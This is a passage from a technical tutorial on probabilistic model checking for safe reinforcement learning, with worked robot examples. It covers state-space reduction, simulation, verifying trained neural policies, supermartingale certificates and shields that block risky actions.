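
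The saving depends on how regular the model is and on the order in which the diagram tests the variables. Suppose a model has two groups of 15 yes-or-no variables, and the condition is that each variable in one group equals its partner in the other. If the diagram tests each variable right after its partner, it has 45 tests. If it tests the whole first group before the second, it needs a separate branch for every combination of the first 15 values and has 98,301 tests.

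Value iteration works poorly with decision diagrams because it can give nearly every state a different number, leaving few identical parts to share. PRISM's *hybrid* engine therefore keeps the transitions in a diagram and the numbers in an ordinary array. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker reported in 2004 that this handled systems about ten times larger than explicit storage did, at nearly the same speed. But the array still needs eight bytes per state, so it can't hold values for 10³⁰ states. The graph search for sure and almost-sure guarantees needs no such array, so an engineer may be able to prove that a collision is impossible even when the model is far too large to compute the collision's probability.

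### Merging states

All the processes in the consensus algorithm follow the same rules. If the property concerns only whether they agree, which process has just flipped its coin doesn't matter, so a tool can merge states that differ only in this respect. For ten processes, merging reduces the model from 2.76 billion states to 136,708.

More generally, a tool can merge two states if they have the same labels and their actions lead to each group of merged states with the same probabilities. This relation is called *bisimulation*, and merging states related in this way doesn't change the answer to any PCTL or LTL question about the labels the tool kept. Storm can merge states in a model stored as a decision diagram, which helps because a tool with explicit storage would normally have to build the full model before shrinking it.

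Merging states fails when components are nearly but not exactly alike. Thirty identical robots, each at its own doorway and either waiting, through or in collision, have 3³⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁴) joint states. Counting only how many robots are waiting, through or in collision reduces these to 496. If every robot has a slightly different collision probability, none of the joint states merge.

*Abstraction* merges states that behave differently, and gives a range rather than an exact answer. Suppose the doorway robot's battery has 1,000 levels, and a fast move ends in a collision with probability 0.01 above 20% charge and 0.03 below. The chance of waiting again is always 0.09. A tool can ignore the battery level and let an imaginary second player choose between the two cases at every step. The maximum risk is 0.011 if that player tries to prevent collisions and 0.033 if it tries to cause them. The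 true maximum lies between these figures.

That is enough to prove a claim of "at most 0.05". For a claim of "at most 0.02", the range is too wide, so the tool *refines* the abstraction by splitting the battery level at 20%. Storm uses games like this even for MDPs with infinitely many states. The tool may still have to split so often that the model becomes nearly as large as the original, or it may never reach a narrow enough range.

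### Exploring only the likely states

Many states in a large model are so improbable that they can hardly affect the answer. A tool can therefore explore only part of the model and compute the risk twice, first treating every unexplored state as safe and then treating every unexplored state as a collision. The true risk lies between the two results, which differ by no more than the highest probability of leaving the explored part.

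A doorway model that counts attempts without limit has infinitely many states, but a tool can compute bounds by exploring only some of them. If the robot always goes fast, exploring six attempts brings the bounds within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of each other, because the chance of still waiting after six is 0.09⁶. If the policy isn't fixed, the tool needs about 45 attempts, similar to the number interval iteration needed. Andriushchenko and colleagues list two tools that work this way: PET, which adds partial exploration to value iteration, and STAMINA, which explores infinite models of processes such as chemical reactions and passes the explored part to PRISM or Storm.

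The method saves little when probability is spread evenly over very many states. It also needs care over long periods, because small probabilities accumulate.

### Checking components separately

If the models of a camera and a robot have a million states each, the combined model can have 10¹² states. *Assume-guarantee* checking avoids building the combined model. An engineer might first show from the camera's model alone that, with probability at least 0.99, the camera gives a warning before a person enters the doorway, whatever the robot does. The tool then checks the robot's model in an environment that can do anything consistent with that guarantee.

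Suppose the robot hits the person with probability at most 0.001 after a warning and at most 0.1 without one. The risk for one person is then at most 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002. The second check is a multi-objective query because it computes the highest risk subject to a limit on how often the assumption fails.

Someone has to find a useful assumption, and the resulting bound may be loose. For example, if the camera fails only in bright light, when the robot's own sensors work perfectly, the true risk is below 0.002, but the two separate checks can't show it. When the parts influence each other at every step, an adequate assumption may be nearly as large as the part it replaces.

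### Simulation

*Statistical model checking* runs the model many times and counts how often the event happens. It never stores the whole state space, so the number of states hardly matters. With 18,445 runs, an estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, whether the model has three states or 10³⁰. The result is not certain, since up to one in twenty such estimates may be further off.

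Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more runs. If an accident has probability 10⁻⁶, a sample of 18,445 runs will most likely contain none. To estimate the probability to within 10% of its value, the engineer needs about 384 million runs, which take more than four days at a millisecond each.

*Importance splitting* reduces the number of simulations needed when an accident develops in stages. Suppose there are three stages, and a run has a 1% chance of getting through each. The tool runs 10,000 simulations to the end of the first stage, restarts 10,000 from the roughly 100 that got that far, and repeats this for the last stage. The product of the three observed fractions estimates the accident's probability with a typical error of about 17%. Ordinary simulation would need about 34 million full runs for the same accuracy. *Importance sampling* instead makes failures more frequent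 in the simulation and gives each one less weight to compensate. Both methods require rough knowledge of how the accident happens, and a poor choice of stages can miss another route to it.

QComp 2023 included ten rare-event problems. Ragtimer, one of the competing tools, guides its simulations towards the event and then computes a lower bound on the event's probability from the states it found. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

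Simulation also needs a rule for choosing actions, and that rule may underestimate the worst-case probability by far more than the fair coin did in the doorway example. If a disaster follows from one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, a simulator that chooses at random finds it about once in a million runs, while the worst policy causes it every time. Trying many policies helps, but the worst one found gives only a lower bound on the worst-case probability. Fixing the policy in advance, even if it is a neural network, removes this problem.

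### Models with unknowns, opponents or limited sensors

Published comparisons of the tools on richer models are limited. QComp 2023 included 16 problems on stochastic games and three on partially observable MDPs. It included no performance tests on parametric models or on models with uncertain probabilities.

In parametric models, the number of unknown parameters can matter more than the number of states. Searching for one set of parameter values that works is easier than computing the full formula. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) reports such a search for a satellite that has to avoid collisions, using a model with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. A successful search shows that suitable values exist, which is weaker than showing that every plausible value is safe.

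Interval MDPs need only a little more computation per round than ordinary ones. At each state, the tool sorts the possible next states by their current estimates and gives the worst ones as much probability as the ranges permit. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) handled models with hundreds of millions of transitions in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that polynomial time is enough even for parity conditions when the policy is fixed and linear constraints describe the uncertainty.

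A round of value iteration takes about as much computation for a turn-based game as for an MDP of the same size. If the players move at the same time, the tool has to solve a small game at every state in every round, since a player's best strategy may be to choose a move at random. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that solving these simultaneous-move games approximately, for parity conditions, is in NP ∩ coNP.

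Partially observable models grow fastest because the best action depends on everything the agent has observed. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are over a million histories after ten steps and about 10¹² after twenty. PAYNT, another tool in the competition, searches directly for controllers with a small memory, which can show what one controller achieves but not what others might do. For a worst-case safety bound, an engineer can assume the agent sees everything and check an ordinary MDP, which is possible for much larger models. The bound is valid because an agent that sees everything can also follow any policy available to one with limited sensors, but Hensel and colleagues warn that it may be too pessimistic. In their example, an opponent who is supposed to guess a secret would already know it.

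## Tests on trained reinforcement-learning policies

After training, an engineer can freeze the policy and check it alone, which often gives a stronger guarantee than a bound over all policies. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its weights. The simplest method avoids this problem by treating the network as a function from states to actions.

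### Following the network through the model

The engineer supplies the trained network and an MDP of its environment. The tool then works as follows:

1. It gives the initial state to the network and records the action that comes back.
2. It adds the possible outcomes of that action to a new model, with their probabilities.
3. It repeats this for every new state until no new states appear.
4. It checks the resulting Markov chain.

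If the network selects a slow move at the doorway, the tool never adds the outcomes of a fast move, so the chain contains no collision state.

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced a tool that builds the chain in this way and passes it to Storm. The number of layers and neurons doesn't limit the method, since the tool only needs the network's answers. An engineer can run it at any stage of training, though for an agent that is still learning the result holds only until the next update. They tested it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

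| Task | States in the MDP | States the policy reaches | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Falls in with probability 0.18 | Under 1 second |
| Drive a taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Runs out of fuel with probability 0 | 5 seconds |
| Play a James Bond game | 172,032 | 159,744 | Game ends within 15 steps with probability 0.23 | 33 minutes |
| Avoid two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Collides after 471 steps on average | 56 minutes |
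| The same, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | Collides after 546 steps on average | 70 minutes |
| The same, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Check failed | – |

Fixing the policy removed 97% of the taxi's states but only 7% of the states on the 10 × 10 grid. The resulting Markov chain for the grid still contains all one million placements of an agent and two obstacles on 100 squares. The saving came from the transitions, which fell from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain. Building the model took 52 of the 56 minutes.

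The frozen lake shows why it helps to know what other policies could achieve. The ice is slippery, so a move goes as intended only a third of the time. On the standard map, no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.82, so the trained agent already did this as well as possible. A policy that keeps pressing against the top edge of the map never falls in, but it also doesn't reach the goal. Whether a 0.18 risk of falling in is acceptable depends on how much the task matters.

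### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that assigns a probability to each action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The 2022 tool simplified such policies by following only the most probable action, which can miss a risk entirely. Suppose that, at the doorway, the network assigns probability 0.9 to going slowly and 0.1 to going fast. The tool would consider only the slow action and report a collision probability of 0. Under the full policy, each attempt ends in a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and gets the robot through with probability 0.18, so the robot eventually collides with probability 0.001/0.181, or about 0.0055.

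Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, corrected this. Their method keeps every action to which the network gives a positive probability, then weights each action's outcomes by that probability, as in the calculation above. They compared it with the older shortcut and with a check of the whole MDP, which gives the highest probability under any policy:

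| Query | Most probable action only | All actions, weighted | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the agent crosses the road | 0.7 (2.5 s) | 0.7 (11 s) | 1.0 (0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: the agent collides | 0.0 (146 s) | 1.0 (1,313 s) | 1.0 (0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: the agent collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (1.5 s) | 0.84 (1,325 s) | 1.0 (2.0 s) |

In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall while objects fall, the shortcut showed no risk for an agent that is certain to collide (probability 1.0). The query has no time limit, so a small chance of a wrong move at every level would be enough to produce that probability.

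The weighted method built as many states as the full MDP in all three games, including 40,960 for Crazy Climber. This is likely to happen often, because the usual way of turning a network's scores into probabilities gives every action a nonzero probability. For policies of this kind, the method gives a more relevant answer than the worst case but may not make a large model easier to store. It also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that uses only the current state.

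More recent work has mostly applied the method to new tasks. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trained a network to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a fixed budget. The trained policy let the bridges become unsafe with probability 3.5%, while the lowest probability any policy could achieve in the model was 0. To measure how much one maintenance action mattered without retraining the network, Gross replaced it with another throughout the policy and checked the policy again. The network also gave far more weight to the first bridge than to the others. However, Gross made up the deterioration rates, and the model assumes that inspectors' ratings are correct, although in practice their ratings of the same component can differ by several points.

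In a second paper of that name, Gross (2026) checked a policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire within five days. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) used a model of intensive care small enough for Storm to check in full. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) used Pmax and Pmin as a reference for judging policies written by language models.

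### Continuous states

The state of a cart balancing a pole consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Each of these can take infinitely many values, so no tool can query a network in every state. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) presented the MOSAIC algorithm, which groups the states into boxes that each cover a range of values for each variable.

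The algorithm must first determine what the network does throughout a box. Suppose a robot approaching a wall brakes if its network's output is negative and coasts if it is positive. For distances between 1.0 and 1.2 metres, the algorithm might pass ranges of values through the network's layers and calculate that the output lies between −0.4 and 0.5. This leaves the action undecided, so the algorithm splits the box at 1.1 metres. If the output then lies between −0.4 and −0.1 on the nearer half and between 0.1 and 0.5 on the farther half, the robot brakes throughout the nearer half and coasts throughout the farther one.

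Next, the algorithm uses a model of the robot's motion to draw a new box around every state the robot could reach next from each half. Repeating this produces an MDP whose states are boxes. As in the abstraction that ignored the battery level, the choice in this MDP represents the missing detail, which here is the part of the box the robot is in. PRISM computes the maximum failure probability by taking the worst part at every step, so the result is an upper bound for every starting state in the box. If the bound is too high, the algorithm splits the starting boxes.

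Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and a cart-pole. Each controller was a network with three layers of 64 neurons, and a fault made it carry out each action twice with probability 0.2. For some of the pendulum's starting states, the upper bound on the probability of failure within seven steps was zero. After 50 rounds of splitting, this safe region was larger and the bounds elsewhere were lower. The pendulum's MDP grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart-pole analysis took about 30 minutes, and its MDP had up to 75,000 states.

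A seven-step guarantee covers very little time. The training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and at the cart task's standard 0.02 seconds per step, seven steps would last 0.14 seconds. Longer horizons are hard because the number of boxes grows so quickly. If the network's decision splits each box in two and a fault may or may not follow, one starting box can lead to 4⁷ = 16,384 boxes after seven steps and over a million after ten. The bounds also become looser, because each box includes some states the system can't reach, and the next box must include the states that would follow from those.

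Gross and Spieker describe two later developments. In 2021, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker published a method for proving that a network keeps a system in a safe region indefinitely. In 2022, Bacci and Parker extended the box approach to policies that choose actions at random, using interval MDPs and more flexible shapes than boxes. According to Gross and Spieker, these methods still don't scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

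### A function that bounds the risk

A *supermartingale certificate* can bound a probability over an infinite state space with no time limit. It is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state.
- From any state that isn't bad, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(s).

If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching a bad state from a starting state s₀ is at most B(s₀).

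We can prove this by following many runs from s₀ and stopping each one as soon as it enters a bad state. The average value of B over all the runs starts at B(s₀) and never rises. After n steps, B is at least 1 for every run that has entered a bad state and at least 0 for every other run, so the average is at least the probability of having entered a bad state within n steps. That probability is therefore at most B(s₀). This bound holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit.

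The three numbers that certified the doorway's collision bound (0.011, 0 and 1) are a certificate of this kind. For an infinite model, a formula takes the place of the list. Suppose a robot is x centimetres from a ledge. At each step, it moves one centimetre away with probability 0.51 and one centimetre closer with probability 0.49. There is no limit to how far away it can get, so the model has infinitely many states. Let

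B(x) = (49/51)ˣ.

At the ledge, B(0) = 1. Elsewhere, the expected value after one step is

0.51 × (49/51)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.49 × (49/51)ˣ⁻¹ = (0.49 + 0.51) × (49/51)ˣ = B(x),

so B never rises on average. A robot that starts 10 centimetres from the ledge falls with probability at most 0.67, and one that starts 100 centimetres away falls with probability at most 0.018.

These bounds happen to be exact, but a valid certificate can give a loose bound. The function 0.98ˣ also passes the test and gives a bound of 0.13 from 100 centimetres. The function 0.95ˣ would give 0.006, which is below the true risk, but it fails the test because its expected value rises by about 0.03% at each step. Because the test rejects such functions, a bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false guarantee.

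### Certificates for other claims

Harold Kushner published a bound of this kind in 1965, but researchers have only recently extended it to general temporal properties. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gave the first certificates for upper and lower bounds on the probability of any LTL formula.

Their method combines two arguments. Suppose there is a charger where the ledge was, and we want to show that the robot is likely to reach it from 10 centimetres away. One function gives an upper bound on the probability that the robot first wanders as far as some limit, such as 50 centimetres. A second function shows that the robot can't stay between the charger and the limit forever. The robot's distance to the limit can be used as this second function because it falls by 0.02 centimetres a step on average and can't go below zero. The robot must therefore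 reach either the charger or the limit, and the probability that it reaches the charger first is at least 1 minus the first bound. This lower bound is 0.62 for a limit of 50 centimetres, 0.66 for 100 and 0.6702 for 200. The true probability is 0.6703.

To find the functions automatically, Abate and colleagues restrict them mainly to polynomials and use the program Z3 to find the coefficients. On the charger example, polynomials of degree 2 gave a lower bound of 0.380 in 9 seconds, and degree 5 gave 0.621 in 88 seconds. They also bounded the probability that a walker starting at 50 reaches 100 before falling below 10. Degree 2 put it between 0.610 and 1, and degree 5 put it between 0.807 and 0.880. The exact value is about 0.828. The program could also choose a setting for a simple controller in 13 seconds that made this probability at least 0.95. The examples were small random processes like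 these, with no neural networks.

Training may already produce a function that can be turned into a certificate. A *value function* gives a policy's expected discounted reward from each state, and many reinforcement-learning methods estimate one. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a policy almost surely satisfies an LTL formula and makes progress within a bounded average time, then its value function, with a suitable reward, can be turned into a certificate that the policy almost surely satisfies the formula.

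Suppose the slow robot at the doorway receives a reward of 1 at every step once it is through, with a discount factor of 0.99. The value is 100 when the robot is through and about 90.8 while it waits. Subtracting these values from 100 gives 0 and about 9.2. When the robot is waiting, this difference falls from 9.2 to an average of 8.3 after one step. A difference that keeps falling by a fixed amount on average can't stay above zero forever, so the robot almost surely gets through.

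The theorem covers continuous states, but the experiments used only a small grid world. The researchers calculated the value functions there by solving equations and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM. A neural network's estimate of the value function would contain errors, so someone would still have to check that the estimate meets the theorem's conditions.

### Certificates for neural controllers

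When a neural network controls the system, a polynomial may be too simple to describe the risk, so researchers often train a second network as the certificate. The training program adjusts this network until it meets the conditions on a sample of states. A separate verifier then tries to prove the conditions for all states, and returns any violations for further training. The verifier checks a grid of points and uses a limit on how fast the certificate can change to cover the gaps between them. If the certificate can change by at most 10 per metre and the nearest grid point is at most a millimetre away, its value between grid points is within 0.01 of a value the verifier has checked.

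*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UniQQ, a tool for controllers whose sensors have random errors. UniQQ first searches for a certificate that covers every possible sensor error. The resulting guarantee is sure, because it excludes an unsafe outcome on every path, although the paper calls it almost-sure. If UniQQ finds no certificate, it searches for upper and lower bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is close to zero, it searches for bounds on the probability of staying safe until a deadline.

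The simplest bound with a deadline lets the expected value of B rise by up to c at each step. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

1 − B(s₀) − cT,

if B is at least 1 in every unsafe state. With B(s₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the guarantee is 0.98 for 100 steps, 0.89 for 1,000 steps and nothing at all for 9,900. Zhi and colleagues also derived an exponential version, which gave better lower bounds over long periods in their tests.

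UniQQ was tested on the pendulum, the pole and cart, and two other standard control tasks, with several levels of sensor error. It proved all four controllers safe without sensor errors. At the highest level of error, simulations of every task included failures, so none of the controllers could be guaranteed safe with certainty. Computing a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for unlimited time took between 5 and 39 minutes on average, depending on the task, and computing an upper bound took between 15 and 48. Relaxing the third condition so that it looked two steps ahead reduced these times by about a quarter but gave looser bounds.

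In all the tests, the simulated probability of staying safe lay between the two bounds, but the published bounds are averages over 10,000 starting states. The average lower bound can be 0.95 even if the bound is 0 for one starting state in twenty, so an engineer who needs a guarantee for every starting state needs the lowest of the lower bounds, not their average.

Certificates that guarantee higher reliability are harder to verify. Badings, Koops and colleagues studied the probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe region in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). Their certificate must be at most 1 at the start and, for a guarantee of 0.999999, at least a million in the unsafe region. If the two regions are half a metre apart, the certificate must rise by about two million per metre, and the verifier needs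 an extremely fine grid. Taking the certificate's logarithm reduces the rise to about 28 per metre. With this change and better bounds on steepness, they verified probabilities as high as 0.999999.

Researchers have since tried to handle more variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and ten billion for five. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for a random growth process with three to five variables, where a method from 2025 had failed. It also reports controllers trained together with certificates for four systems, including a pendulum with limited torque and a chaotic system with added noise. Each controller was certified to reach its goal safely with a probability of at least 0.95.

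Larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) learns certificates from data for high-dimensional *monotone* systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable later. The temperatures of connected rooms often behave like this. For such a system, the verifier only has to check a finite number of places near the boundary of the safe region, and the amount of data needn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. But a swinging pendulum isn't monotone, since pulling it further to the right makes it swing further to the left.

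Moving obstacles and long horizons create a different problem, because one fixed function has to describe the risk at every moment. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) instead uses polynomials that change over time. These polynomials gave higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than a fixed polynomial on every system and horizon tested.

### The environment's dynamics

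All these probabilities depend on a description of the environment. COOL-MC needs an MDP, MOSAIC needs the equations of motion and the fault probabilities, and most certificates need the distribution of the noise to calculate an expected value. With COOL-MC, an engineer can train the network in one simulator and check it in a separately written MDP. Gross and colleagues point out that the tool assumes no formal relation between the simulator and the MDP, so the engineer has to make sure they match.

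Small errors in the dynamics can matter a great deal when there is no time limit. Suppose the robot near the ledge really moves away with probability 0.50 instead of 0.51. It then eventually falls with probability 1 from any distance, while the certificate still gives a bound of 0.018 from 100 centimetres. Repeating the check with the correct probability would reveal the error, because the certificate's expected value would rise by about 0.08% at each step. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses the related problem of recovering guarantees from an existing certificate after the system's dynamics have changed, but the engineer first has to find out that they have changed.

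## Blocking unsafe actions while an agent learns

A learning robot has to try actions before it knows what they do, so it can have hundreds of collisions while learning a policy that later passes every check. A *shield* blocks actions that a model check has marked as too risky, during learning or in use. If a shield blocks "fast" at the doorway, Pmax[F collision] falls from 1/91 to 0. The robot then can't collide in the model under any policy, however little it has learned.

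### Building a shield

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, describe a construction with three steps:

1. The engineer models only what matters for safety. For a delivery drone, this includes buildings and wind but not the temperature.
2. A tool computes the risk of each action in each state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
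3. The shield removes every action whose risk is above a chosen limit.

The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · Pmin(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and Pmin(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. At the doorway, the risk of going fast is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, because a robot that is still waiting can go slowly from then on. The risk of going slowly is 0. A limit of 0.005 therefore blocks "fast", and a limit of 0.02 allows it.

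In some states, every action's risk may be above the limit. The shield then usually falls back on the least risky action, so violations can still happen.

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is too risky. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, while pre-shields need one that can limit its choices to the permitted actions.

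*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library based on Tempest. The user supplies a PRISM model, a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` and a limit such as 0.05, and the library builds the shield. It uses sound algorithms by default, because an underestimated risk could make a dangerous action look acceptable. The user must also write a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's variables. If that function has a bug, the shield looks up the risk for the wrong state.

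### Shields that rule out every violation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its shields give sure guarantees by treating the environment as an opponent and permitting an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the opponent does. At the doorway, such a shield blocks "fast".

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If a controller opened the valve at 95 litres, the tank could gain 6 litres and overflow before the valve could close again. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, but the agent can still learn which water levels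 save energy. The engineer needs to know the range of each flow but not how probable each rate is.

The game for the tank had 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested robots on grids, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen without changing how well the agent played.

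If a burst pipe let in 3 litres a second, the tank's guarantee would no longer hold. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent, so from that point the shield permits every action. An engineer would want an alarm when this happens.

### Keeping the goal reachable

A robot that never moves is safe but does not finish its task. To help the agent finish, a shield can also block any action that might put the goal out of reach. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. The engineer can use the graph procedure for almost-sure reachability to find the actions to block.

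This keeps success possible but doesn't make the agent pursue it. Suppose the doorway robot can also stand still, which the shield permits because the robot could still get through later. If the robot picks a permitted action at random on 5% of its steps, it goes slowly at least 2.5% of the time. Its chance of getting through is then at least 0.0025 per step, so it almost surely succeeds, after at most 400 steps on average. The guarantee ends if the engineer turns off random exploration after training, because a robot that has learned to stand still will then do so forever.

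### Shields that allow some risk

Often no policy can rule out harm completely, or the only one that can is useless. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that let the agent take small risks. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if

δ · risk(s, a) > the lowest risk in s.

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions with up to twice the lowest risk. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk. It would block "fast" at the doorway for every δ above 0. A fixed limit on risk avoids this problem.

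They tested the shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The dots don't affect safety, and leaving them out reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². This was still far too large to check at once, so they ran a separate check for each decision, looking only ten steps ahead and treating one ghost at a time. The largest maze needed 269,426 checks, which took about five and a half hours. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

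| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

Every game that the player doesn't win ends in capture. In the smallest maze, the shield reduced captures from 96% of games to 16%. In the largest, the shield only delayed capture, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

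A shield can fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, and the other is more rewarding but dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

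For a system that keeps running, the lookahead needs a limit, because risk accumulates. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting it to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

### A limit per action is not a limit per run

With a limit of 0.02, the shield lets the robot go fast at every doorway, so it doesn't reduce the 67% chance of a collision over 100 doorways. Even at a single doorway, the collision probability can exceed the limit. A limit of exactly 0.01 permits "fast", but a robot that goes fast on every attempt collides with probability 0.011. The shield calculated 0.01 by assuming the robot would go slowly after the first attempt, but nothing forces it to.

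In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose a safe action or one that causes harm with probability 0.1. The total probability of harm must be at most 0.1. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could still act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times causes harm with probability 0.34. An engineer can find such problems by computing Pmax for the MDP with the blocked actions removed.

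*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot always enforce a limit on risk over the whole run and also allow every acceptable policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to door A or door B, where it can either go round safely or push through, which always causes a collision. If the limit on the probability of collision is 0.5, a policy of pushing at only one of the doors is acceptable, but a policy of pushing at both is not, because the robot is then certain to collide. When the robot tries to push at A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at B. The shield must therefore either permit pushing at both doors, which fails to enforce the limit, or forbid it at one or both, which blocks an acceptable policy.

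Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by making the agent commit itself in advance. The agent starts each run with a risk budget equal to the limit. Whenever it acts, it also assigns a new budget to each possible next state, subject to two rules:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.
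- No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

In the example with two doors, the robot could assign 1 to door A and 0 to door B, or the reverse, but it has to decide before the coin lands.

The lowest achievable risk in an unsafe state is 1, so the budget there must be 1. The budget is never negative and never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale certificate. By the same proof as before, the probability of harm during the run is at most the starting budget. This holds both while the agent is learning and afterwards.

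Suppose the doorway robot has a budget of 0.02 for 100 doorways. To go fast once, it must set aside 0.01 × 1 for a collision. The remaining 0.01 is spread over the collision-free outcomes, which have a total probability of 0.99. If the robot divides it evenly, each of these outcomes gets a budget of about 0.0101. A second fast attempt leaves about 0.0001, which is too little for a third. The total probability of a collision over the two attempts is 0.0199.

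Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who called the budget a "safety level", tested the method on six tasks, with limits of 0.001 to 0.05 on the probability of harm. The safety models ranged from 81 states to just over 100,000, and the largest was for a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. On the four grid tasks, they also reached or came close to the maximum reward of 1. Two standard methods that constrain expected cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also seemed to learn the constraints, but neither achieved a good reward on every task. The shielded agents usually learned a little more slowly than unshielded ones. The difference was much larger on two tasks where the direct route led through lava and the agent had to find a bridge or a way round.

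The guarantee applies to each episode separately, not to training as a whole. In the lava tasks, the probability of falling into the lava was limited to 0.01 per episode, and training ran for 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, which makes at least 333 episodes. Over 333 episodes, an agent could have a 0.96 probability of falling in at least once and still meet the limit. This may be acceptable in a simulator. To keep the risk below 1% over the same number of episodes on a real robot, the engineer would have to set the limit at about 0.00003 per episode.

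### Errors in the shield's model

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield depends on its model. It can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't make a vision system recognise an obstacle. If worn wheels raise the risk of a fast move to 0.03, a shield with a limit of 0.02 should block the move, but one built from the old model will still permit it. A sure shield would block "fast" with either model.

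Size is another limit. The review reports that shields can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. TempestPy has to list every state, which restricts it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer also say that reinforcement-learning researchers have made little use of shields, partly because few of them know how to write the models. To help, their library automatically generates PRISM models for a collection of grid worlds.

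### Do shields make agents too cautious?

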